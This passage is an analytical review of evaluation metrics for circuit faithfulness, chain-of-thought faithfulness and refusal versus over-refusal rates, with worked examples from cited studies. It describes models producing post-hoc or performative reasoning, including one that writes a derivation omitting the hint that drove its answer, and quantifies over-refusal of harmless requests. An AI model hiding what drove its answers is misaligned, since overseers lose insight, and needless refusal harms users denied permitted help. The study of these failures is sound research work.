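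Another option is to report how many edges a method needs to reach a chosen level of faithfulness. For a level of 0.8, A needs 1% of the edges and B needs 10%. For 0.95, B needs less than 20% and A needs more than 50%. The choice of level can therefore reverse the ranking too, but readers can see and question the level more easily than the weights in an area under the curve.

### What counts as an edge

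The horizontal axis is meaningful only if the tested circuit contains only the edges it is supposed to. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark limits the problem by counting a whole node as all of its outgoing edges, so every edge kept by a method that selects nodes adds to the circuit's measured size.

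Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that researchers can extract many different circuits for the same task. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of continuing a sequence of tokens the model has already seen. Some extractions used common tokens and others used rare ones. The circuits differed, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

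In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in GPT-2 Small, using sentences built from different templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Wu and colleagues argue that there may be no single circuit that covers every way of expressing a task.

The two results are compatible, since one study varied how common the tokens were and the other varied the sentence structure. Still, Bayat Makou and colleagues' work gives a reason not to infer different mechanisms from different edges alone. Researchers can check whether the mechanisms differ by testing circuits found with one template on the others. Until they do, a faithfulness curve averaged over several templates may not describe any one of them well.

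### When the worse circuit scores higher

The height of the curve can also mislead. Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits also better reproduces the model's answers. They ran four discovery methods up to 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which removes edges whose replacement has little effect) and Edge-SP (which learns which edges to keep).

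They measured faithfulness by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They then checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always using resampling. For one task, comparing years, they counted correct answers instead. The table shows how often the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on this second test and, in brackets, by how many percentage points on average.

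| Discovery method | Resampling | Average signal | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resample ablation, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. Random choice would be wrong about half the time, so faithfulness is informative, but with zero ablation it is often only slightly better than chance.

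Most of the mistakes under resampling are small. If each prompt has one answer, 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals give 300 results, so a gap of one percentage point is three answers. Some of these reversals are probably noise. Others may occur because closeness of probabilities and agreement of answers are different measures. A small change in probability can flip an answer when the model is undecided.

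Geng and colleagues also found larger failures when they made circuits by randomly swapping edges in and out of known ones. For one artificial model with a known mechanism, evaluation with zeros ranked the true circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the circuit with the higher faithfulness matched the model's answers less often, by an average of 61 percentage points.

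Geng and colleagues attribute this to ablation changing the conditions in which a circuit works. The circuit's components still compute, but ablation replaces some of their inputs with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. One circuit may work better than another with these unusual inputs without being closer to what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. The search could try up to 50 restorations per case and needed only one to work, so 96% is not the success rate of a typical restoration. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the connection groups outside the circuit was enough, which supports the explanation.

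Changing the formula does not solve the problem. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of all the pairs from these four tasks when it was based on output probabilities, and 16.4% when it was based on logit differences, which the benchmark's formula uses. Averaging over sizes does not solve it either, because both circuits in each pair are the same size.

### Scores for a single prompt

Faithfulness is least stable when researchers explain how a model answered a single question. Wu and Barez give examples from a marketing exam, using a small Llama model. They define m as the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

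On one question, m was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the full model when a generic prompt replaced the question, and 0.10 for the circuit. The first two values differ by only 0.12, so exceeding the full model's m by 0.14 gave the circuit a faithfulness of 2.15. On another question, the full model's m was 0.96 with the question and 0.53 with the generic prompt, while the circuit's was −0.13, for a faithfulness of −1.57. The model scored well there even without the question, perhaps because it favours certain answer positions.

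Wu and colleagues likewise find that extremely poor scores on individual prompts often result from how the measure is defined, not from defects in the circuit. The scores tend to be worst where the model's own change between the corrupted and original prompts is small, because the measure divides by that change. On IOI, where researchers design the prompts to produce a clear change, Wu and Barez found that faithfulness mostly stayed between 0 and 1. On astronomy questions, it fluctuated widely as circuits grew, even after averaging over all 152 questions.

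They propose a bounded alternative based on the same distance as CMD:

A circuit's faithfulness can be scored as 1 − min(1, |m(full model) − m(circuit)| ÷ |m(full model) − m(corrupted prompt)|), where m is the task metric.

This score is 1 for a perfect match and can't fall below 0. Both examples above score 0 because each circuit differs from the full model by more than the corrupted prompt does. The lower limit keeps a few extreme prompts from dominating an average, but it also gives the same score to a circuit that misses by slightly more than the corrupted prompt does and one that misses by ten times as much.

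On this scale, Wu and Barez found circuits that scored about 0.6 on average on exam questions while using only 1.3% of the edges. The usual method needed about 52% of the edges to do as well. To find theirs, they built ten candidate circuits for each question, one from the original wording and one from each of nine paraphrases, and kept the one that scored highest on that question. Some of the gain may therefore be luck from taking the best of ten scores, although circuits from different paraphrases did share many edges in the cases Wu and Barez examined.

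### Deletion curves

Similar problems arose earlier with feature attribution, which estimates how much each word or pixel in an input contributed to a model's output. To test an attribution, researchers delete the words or pixels in order of their supposed importance and plot how the model's confidence falls. A good attribution should produce a steep early drop, and researchers usually summarize this deletion curve by the area over it.

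*Normalized AOPC* (Edin et al., 2024) showed that the highest and lowest possible areas depend on the model. A model that reacts strongly to any deletion can get a larger area than another even if its explanations are no better. The paper therefore rescales each area using the model's own limits, which sometimes changed the results radically in its experiments. Rescaling makes comparisons between models fairer, but the result is still an average over the whole deletion curve, so it can't show whether the model's confidence fell after the first few words were deleted or only after most of the text was gone.

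## Cutting short a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves answers to hard questions. The text is also much easier to read than a circuit, so a person or a second model can check it for mistakes or bad intentions. That check works only if the reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model might choose an answer first and write a plausible argument for it afterward, which is called post-hoc reasoning.

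### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a chain of thought after each sentence, make the model answer at once, and record whether that answer matches the one it gave after the complete text. If the match rate is high at the earliest cut, which leaves no reasoning, most of the answers probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

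Plotting the match rate against the share of the text kept gives a curve, and the usual summary is the area over the curve (AOC). Let m₀ be the match rate with no reasoning and mₖ the rate after k of n sentences. If straight lines join the points,

AOC = 1 − (m₀ ÷ 2 + m₁ + … + mₙ₋₁ + mₙ ÷ 2) ÷ n.

An AOC of 0 means cutting the text never changes the answer, and a higher AOC means the answer depends on more of the text. Lanham and colleagues get one figure for a set of questions by averaging the AOCs for chains of different lengths, weighting each length by its share of the chains.

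In another test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there. In the paper's example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After the second model changes the 24% to 20%, the original model arrives at 6%, which isn't among the options, and picks 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 chains of thought per question. Most chains had three to six sentences. The last column of the table is calculated from the two accuracies, as explained below.

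| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Lowest possible match without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | 0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | 0% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | 39% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | 37% |
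| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | 66% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | 92% |

These figures describe one model from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They show that the AOC can vary widely between tasks and has little to do with how much reasoning improves accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the AOC is the same as for MMLU. Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning can be faithful without being helpful. Another possible explanation is that almost any text will sway a model that is unsure of its answer, and that the resulting gains and losses in accuracy largely cancel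 out.

### Two curves with the same area

Suppose two models each write four steps of reasoning and have the following match rates.

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-change model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Gradual model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 |

The average heights of the four segments are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 for the late-change model, and 0.35, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 for the gradual model. Both sets average 0.65, so the area over the curve is 0.35 for both models.

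The late-change model's written reasoning is of little use to someone reading it to oversee the model. Six in ten answers are the same without any reasoning, and the match rate rises only at the last step. That step may only state the answer, since Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always stated its answer in the final steps. The first three steps could then have no effect on the answer, and checking them would reveal little about why the model gave it.

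But a model that adds up a long list of numbers could produce the same curve. No partial sum gives away the total, so the forced answers stay wrong until the end, even though the model needs every line in order to write the next. Early answering can't distinguish this case from decoration because it doesn't let the model continue reasoning after the cut. Adding a mistake to an early step does, and the answer should change if the model is really carrying the numbers forward. (That test has its own blind spot. A model that notices the mistake, corrects it in writing and returns to its original answer gets the same low score as one that ignores its reasoning.)

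Without reasoning, only two in ten of the gradual model's answers match its final ones, about as many as guessing among five options would produce. Each of the four steps raises that share, so an overseer has a reason to read them all. But the rates are averages over many questions and don't show that every step matters to any one answer.

Reporting the match rate without reasoning next to the AOC would be enough to separate these two models, because the rate would be 0.6 for one and 0.2 for the other. Lanham and colleagues used that rate alone to compare models of different sizes, because it took less computation to measure and predicted the AOC well on their tasks.

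### Easy questions, long answers

If a model scores 96% on multiple-choice questions both with and without reasoning, it must be right both times on at least 92% of them, and its two answers to those questions must match. On ARC Easy, the curve therefore had to start at 0.92 or higher, whatever role the reasoning played. In general, the match rate without reasoning is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus one.

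This explains much of the table. Across the eight sets of questions, the rank correlation between AOC and accuracy without reasoning is −0.92, while the correlation between AOC and the accuracy gained from reasoning is only 0.35. A low AOC on easy questions may well correctly indicate that the model didn't need to reason. But it doesn't show whether the same model would rely on its reasoning on hard questions, where an overseer often most wants to read it.

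AOC also depends on the number of answer options. If a model can only guess until the last of four steps, its AOC will be about 0.70 with five options but 0.44 on true-or-false questions.

Length has a further effect on AOC because the horizontal axis is the share of the text. Suppose the gradual model keeps the same reasoning steps but adds four sentences of padding that don't affect its answers. Its AOC falls from 0.35 to 0.175 if the padding comes after the reasoning, and rises to 0.575 if the padding comes before it, because the match rate then stays at 0.2 for the first half of the text.

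The weighting by length can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A has an AOC of 0.22 on three-sentence chains and 0.42 on six-sentence chains, and model B has 0.20 and 0.40. If 80% of A's chains are short and 80% of B's are long, A's overall score is 0.26 and B's is 0.36, even though A has the higher AOC at both lengths.

### Accuracy in disguise

Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. They suggested that people who need faithful explanations might do better with a less capable model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) tested this on three families of openly available models. Both size comparisons used only how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning,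 not the AOC.

Some small models had high match rates simply because they favoured one letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the match rate by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are reordered. The corrected score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), whereas the raw score hardly did (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate at which reasoning changes answers is a poor measure of faithfulness.

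Part of that correlation comes from the correction, which by construction tends to give more accurate models higher scores. With four options, a model that is always right picks the same letter after a shuffle only a quarter of the time, so its match rate of 1 becomes a corrected score of 4. A model that always answers "A" or guesses at random gets a score of 1. The lower limit on matches described above still applies without any correction, but it can be hidden in the raw figures because weak models that favour one letter can also have high match rates.

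Lanham and colleagues already offered one reply in the original paper. They expected capable models to depend less on their written reasoning because such models can often predict the answer without it. On that view, the link with accuracy is a finding about capable models, not a flaw in the measure. Bentham and colleagues object to inferring less faithfulness from less dependence. A capable model may have learned the facts in its written steps during training and may use them whether or not it writes them down. Its reasoning would then describe the computation correctly, but cutting it short would not change the answers, and the AOC would be 0.

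### Checks against known cases

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, constructed pairs of explanations and knew which one in each pair was faithful. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, chosen so that both copies would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, if one copy is given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, both should deny that she is a singer, each because of the occupation it was given. Each copy's explanation is unfaithful to the other copy.

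A graded version of early answering, based on changes in the answer's probability, scored the faithful explanation higher in 29% to 75% of pairs, depending on the task and model. Only one of the eight combinations of task and model was clearly above the 50% expected by chance. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the answer may change simply because a truncated explanation is unusual input for the model. Cutting only between whole sentences, as in the original test, should reduce that problem but may not remove it.

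*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested two measures related to early answering against human judgements of 633 chains of thought. The first is how much the probability of the final answer changes when a single step is missing, and the second is how much the probabilities of all the answers shift from one cut to the next. As detectors of unfaithful reasoning, they had AUCs of 0.349 and 0.374. Both are below 0.5, so chains that people judged unfaithful tended to get better scores than chains judged faithful.

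Using only whether an answer was wrong to identify unfaithful chains gave an AUC of 0.696, because most of those chains led to wrong answers. The argument about disguised accuracy therefore applies to single answers as well as whole models. The reversal was strongest among correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work around a missing step, while one that has built an argument for a particular answer may need every piece of it. People who label reasoning can't see inside the model either, but the reversal also appeared in a test where the researchers knew which answers depended on hints they had planted.

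### A score to improve

Even so, researchers use the AOC as a target. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combine it with three other measures into an overall faithfulness score, which their method is meant to raise. They cite the conference version of Zaman and Srivastava's work as showing that early answering is among the most reliable measures available, though that can be true even if all the available measures are weak.

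The method fine-tunes a model and then prevents it from looking back at the question when it answers, so that it has to rely on its reasoning. The table shows results on a set of true-or-false questions as the researchers hid more of the question from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed when the researchers altered only the reasoning and when they altered only the question. A higher share in the first case and a lower share in the second suggest more faithfulness.

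| Share of question hidden | Accuracy | AOC | Changed with altered reasoning | Changed with altered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 0.22 | 99% | 23% |
| 50% | 74% | 0.50 | 92% | 29% |
| 80% | 77% | 0.68 | 83% | 48% |
| 100% | 71% | 0.74 | 75% | 65% |

The AOC more than tripled while both other measures got worse. With the question hidden and the reasoning cut short, the model has little to base an answer on, so a low match rate is expected. Guesses on true-or-false questions would match half the time, which would keep the AOC below 0.5. An AOC of 0.74 means the early answers disagreed with the final ones more often than guesses would, perhaps because some early answers were invalid.

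Wang and colleagues define reasoning as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning, so hiding the question is the purpose of their method. But most of the gain in AOC comes from hiding the question rather than from fine-tuning. On ARC Easy, hiding the question without any fine-tuning raised the AOC from 0.029 to 0.266, while fine-tuning without hiding the question raised it only to 0.037.

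Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, train a model to write reasoning that others can follow. It earns a reward when other models read the first part of its reasoning, continue from there and reach the same answer. As evidence that this works, they report an average rise in AOC of 0.033 over four benchmarks. But by their description, their curve plots accuracy at each cut, while the original test plots agreement with the model's final answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer at every cut would have an AOC of 0 in the original test and 1 in theirs, so figures from the two kinds of study aren't comparable.

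Sivakumaran and colleagues also found that two measures of faithfulness conflict. They trained a version of the model to admit when a hint in the prompt had changed its answer. The share of such changes that it attributed to the hint rose by 11 to 15 percentage points on the four benchmarks, but its AOC fell on all of them. They conclude that training a model to mention hints treats a symptom. The two measures may also concern different things. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and checks this by replacing all of the reasoning with three dots and seeing whether the answer changes.

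### When the answer forms

An overseer may also want to know whether the answer appears in the text when the model commits to it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a model's activations to estimate how probable the right answer is at each step, and count the model as committed once that probability exceeds 30%. Their measure, belief-CoT agreement, is the share of steps at which either the model has committed and the text already contains the answer, or neither has happened yet. It averaged 62% over nine models and seven benchmarks.

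If a model commits to an answer at step 2 of ten reasoning steps and the text also gives the answer at step 2, agreement is 100%. If the text gives it only at step 10, agreement is 20%, because the two match only at steps 1 and 10. A model that commits and states its answer at step 10 also gets 100%. A model that commits early can therefore have high or low agreement. An overseer would have more reason to worry about the model that commits at step 2 and keeps deliberating in writing until step 10.

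Agreement and a rate of early commitment were almost unrelated across 56 combinations of model and benchmark (correlation 0.05, p = 0.73), though a sample of that size is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. The early-commitment rate is calculated from internal probabilities, not by cutting the text, so the result bears on the AOC only indirectly.

On a planning task called ProsQA, models solved almost none of the problems without reasoning and more than 94% with it, so nearly every correct answer depended on the reasoning. Yet agreement ranged from only 4% to 37%, which suggests that reasoning can be necessary for reaching an answer and still be a poor record of when the answer formed.

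The text a model writes after committing to an answer isn't always padding either. On logical deduction problems, cutting the text at a step where the answer already seemed settled gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than cutting at a nearby step, but on a set of mathematics problems the choice of step made no measurable difference.

### What dependence can establish

A high AOC is evidence that the model's answers depend on its written reasoning, but the text might help for reasons unrelated to what it says. Writing more words gives a model more computation before it answers, and the wording could carry information that a human reader would miss. An AOC alone can't rule out either explanation, but Lanham and colleagues tested both. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots made their model no more accurate than giving it no reasoning, and paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about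 the same, so neither explanation fits their model well.

The reasoning can also leave out the influence that mattered most. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, a Llama model answered "E" to an algebra problem. When the prompt contained a hint towards "B", the model wrote a coherent derivation of "B" that never mentioned the hint. If the model relied on that derivation to answer, cutting it short would change the answer and the AOC would be high, but someone reading the text would not learn about the hint.

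The AOC also counts every changed answer equally. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) raises this objection to tests of medical reasoning, where a switch from a harmless condition to an urgent one counts no more than any other switch. If cutting the reasoning short changes one diagnosis in ten, a hospital needs to know whether the model is switching between two kinds of rash or between indigestion and a heart attack.

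## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Developers train language models to refuse some requests. A model can err by answering a request it should have refused (harmful compliance) or by refusing one it should have answered (over-refusal). Evaluators test for the two errors with separate sets of prompts and report a rate for each.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download, measuring the share of harmless prompts each model refuses (the over-refusal rate) and the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer (the harmful compliance rate). Two of the 21 models also served as judges, classifying each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance, so the measured harmful compliance rate depends more on the choice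 of judge. The table shows results for four models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to test over-refusal.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen dominates Llama and Airavata. DeepSeek refuses slightly fewer harmless prompts than Qwen but complies with more harmful ones, so preferring it for its lower over-refusal makes sense only if one point of over-refusal is worse than about 55 points of harmful compliance.

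A poor model can look good if a report gives only how often it refuses harmful requests, or only how often it refuses harmless ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B to 5.46%. With that defence, the model also refused 75.96% of harmless prompts.

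### One point on an unseen curve

In ROC terms, a refusal is a positive result. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the false positive rate, or over-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A monitor gives every case a score, so its user can trace the curve by moving the threshold, but a released model usually either answers or refuses, so an evaluator gets only one point on that curve.

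Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and 8%. A may be better at telling the two kinds apart, or it may only be stricter. These rates don't show which is true, because they don't measure how B would behave if its developer made it as strict as A.

The evidence on whether models share roughly one curve is mixed. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836), as expected if they were at different points on similar curves. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas, however, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models answered harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. Their models seem to differ in quality as well as strictness,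 and some, like Airavata, had high rates of both errors.

A few models have more than one operating point. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. This makes sense if a larger share of flagged users' requests are harmful. If one in ten of their requests is harmful, against one in a thousand for everyone else, then at the same cost ratio the slope at the best operating point is 1/111 as large for flagged users.

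### Steering at different strengths

Researchers with access to a model's activations can trace more of its curve by steering, which adds a fixed vector, scaled by a multiplier called the strength, to the activations as the model writes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 vectors from different kinds of prompts, including incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as a person and requests for help with crimes. They applied each vector to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at four strengths. For four of the vectors, the table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

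| Source of the vector | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

At full strength, the 11 vectors give similar results. With any of them, the model refuses at least 98% of harmful prompts and at least 88% of harmless ones. At a strength of 30, refusal of harmless prompts ranges from 38% to 82%, while refusal of harmful prompts ranges only from 91% to 99%.

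The same strength pushes some vectors further along the curve than others, which can make their trade-offs look far better. Comparing the vectors at a similar over-refusal rate removes most of the difference. Six readings, some at strength 30 and some at 60, have over-refusal rates between 65% and 71%. In all six, the model refuses 95% to 100% of harmful prompts, and with only 100 such prompts, much of that spread could be noise. Joad and colleagues also conclude that the vectors act as a single control over how often the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it words the refusal. The advice vector may be somewhat worse than the rest, since at strength 30 it makes the model refuse more harmless prompts and answer more harmful ones than the person vector does at strength 60.

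Joad and colleagues also report accuracy. Their test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so accuracy is the average of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. It is 0.50 for most vectors at full strength, because the model refuses everything or nearly everything. It is also 0.50 with no steering, because the researchers built the test set from 100 prompts that the unsteered model had handled correctly and 100 that it had not, with each set split evenly between harmful and harmless. A score of 0.50 can therefore mean either that the model makes each kind of error half the time or that it refuses every prompt.

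At strength 10, accuracy rises to between 0.83 and 0.87, and the steered model makes fewer errors of both kinds than the unsteered model. Some of this improvement may come from the choice of prompts, since a mistake that a model made once won't always recur.

### The price in an equal-weight average

Many safety scores use the same average:

score = ½ × (1 − harmful compliance) + ½ × (1 − over-refusal).

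A one-point rise in harmful compliance lowers this score exactly as much as a one-point rise in over-refusal. If π is the share of requests that are really harmful in use, there are (1 − π) ÷ π harmless requests for every harmful one, so a point of over-refusal produces that many times as many errors as a point of harmful compliance. Because the score treats the two points as equally bad, the number of needless refusals that it counts as equal to one harmful answer is

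W = (1 − π) ÷ π.

Youden's index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic imply the same ratio. W is 9 if one request in ten is harmful, 999 if one in a thousand is, and 99,999 if one in 100,000 is. The average applies the same ratio to every request, though 999 may be much too low for a request that could help someone make a weapon and much too high for a request for an insulting poem.

Pooling all the prompts, instead of averaging the harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates, makes the relative weight of the two rates depend on the size of each test set. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The share of all 450 that a model handles correctly therefore gives the harmful-compliance rate 0.8 times the weight of the over-refusal rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, this weighting implies that one harmful compliance is as bad as 799 over-refusals.

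### Prompts that only look dangerous

These ratios assume that the test rates also hold in ordinary use, but they rarely do. Over-refusal tests mostly consist of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan built a set of about 10,000 such prompts for *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025). They kept a paraphrase only if three classifiers combined gave it a safety score between 0.30 and 0.70, meaning it was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

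Error rates vary greatly with the prompts. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and 4.22% on XSTest, but only 2.80% on a set based on Wikipedia. Claude Fable 5 shows a wider gap between tests and daily use. Its classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that evaluators running a test of long tasks saw them on about 35%. Yet according to early figures from Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of ordinary sessions involved no handover.

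Suppose only 1% of harmless traffic resembles the test prompts, and a model never refuses the other 99%. Each point of over-refusal on the test is then a hundredth of a point in use, and the equal-weight average treats one harmful compliance as being as bad as about 10 refusals of harmless requests, instead of 999. Harmful test prompts can be unrepresentative too. If the tests use cleverer attacks than most people attempt, so that harmful compliance in use is a tenth of the test figure, the ratio rises to about 100. Few developers publish enough about their traffic for an outsider to work out which ratio applies.

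### OPIUM and the refusal vector

A vector that makes a model refuse more harmful requests usually also makes it refuse more harmless ones. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts such a vector to reduce this side effect. Its method, also called OPIUM, searches for a vector that keeps the model's activations close to those of the steered model on harmful prompts and to those of the unsteered model on harmless ones.

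They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with 320 harmful prompts and 318 harmless ones that look risky. A judge sorted the responses to harmless prompts into full answers, safe partial answers and refusals. The last two columns of the table are equal-weight averages calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Harmful compliance | Full answers to harmless prompts | Full or partial answers | Average, full answers only | Average, partial answers included |
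|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.50% | 56.29% | 95.28% | 61.9 | 81.4 |
| Refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% | 88.36% | 62.2 | 87.2 |
| OPIUM | 27.50% | 61.32% | 94.34% | 66.9 | 83.4 |

If only full answers count as help, OPIUM beats the base model on both measures, lowering harmful compliance and raising full answers by 5.0 points each. But each gain is only 16 prompts. If the two versions' results were independent samples, the margin of error on each difference would be 7 or 8 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

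Whether OPIUM is better than the ordinary refusal vector depends on how bad harmful compliance is relative to over-refusal. OPIUM gives 22.96 points more full answers but also 13.44 points more harmful compliance, so it is better only if a point of harmful compliance is no worse than about 1.7 points of over-refusal (22.96 ÷ 13.44). The equal-weight average treats a point of each as equally bad, so it favours OPIUM. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the test rates hold in use, the vector becomes the better choice once one harmful answer is as bad as about 1,700 needless refusals. That number falls to about 17 if only 1% of harmless requests resemble the test prompts and the model answers all the rest.

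If safe partial answers count as help, OPIUM's advantage over the vector in helpfulness shrinks to 5.98 points. The vector then scores better if a point of harmful compliance is considered worse than 0.44 points of over-refusal, so it now has the better equal-weight average. OPIUM also no longer dominates the base model, because the base model helps with three more of the harmless prompts. If partial answers get only some credit, the vector overtakes OPIUM on the equal-weight average once a partial answer is worth more than 56% of a full one.

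Researchers disagree on whether to count partial refusals as refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) treats partial refusals as over-refusal, while *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) counts only explicit refusals. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), a new safety method looks much better than ordinary fine-tuning only if partial refusals don't count. On difficult harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 30.1% against 39.9% for fine-tuning if they don't count, and 39.8% against 40.9% if they do. Individual responses can also be hard to classify. When three members of Joad and colleagues' team labelled 450 responses as refusals or not, they disagreed on about 11%, including some that offered partial help or asked for clarification.

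Aravindan and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, where OPIUM's results look more like a move along the same trade-off than a better trade-off. Harmful compliance was 25.31% for the base model, 15.31% with the vector and 20.31% with OPIUM. Applying the vector to a random half of requests would also give 20.31%, with full answers to 41.35% of harmless prompts against OPIUM's 41.01%. On Qwen, OPIUM does beat random mixing, giving full answers to 61% of harmless prompts compared with about 51% for mixing at the same rate of harmful compliance. A fuller test would also run the ordinary vector at several lower strengths, because one of those might do better than random mixing.

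### Repeated attempts

Someone whose harmful request is refused can try again. Suppose two models each comply with 1% of harmful requests on a single attempt. One, an erratic model, has an independent 1% chance of complying each time it receives any harmful request. By the formula used earlier for repeated false alarms, it complies at least once with 9.6% of requests after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. The other, a consistent model, always complies with the same 1% of requests and never with the rest, so its rate stays at 1% after any number of attempts.

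The consistent model isn't necessarily safer. If its 1% consists of every request about one kind of weapon, anyone who wants that weapon gets help at once. A single-attempt average can't distinguish the two models. Evaluators also often use a setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next word, as Al Hasan and Biswas did, so they would learn little from sending the same prompt again.

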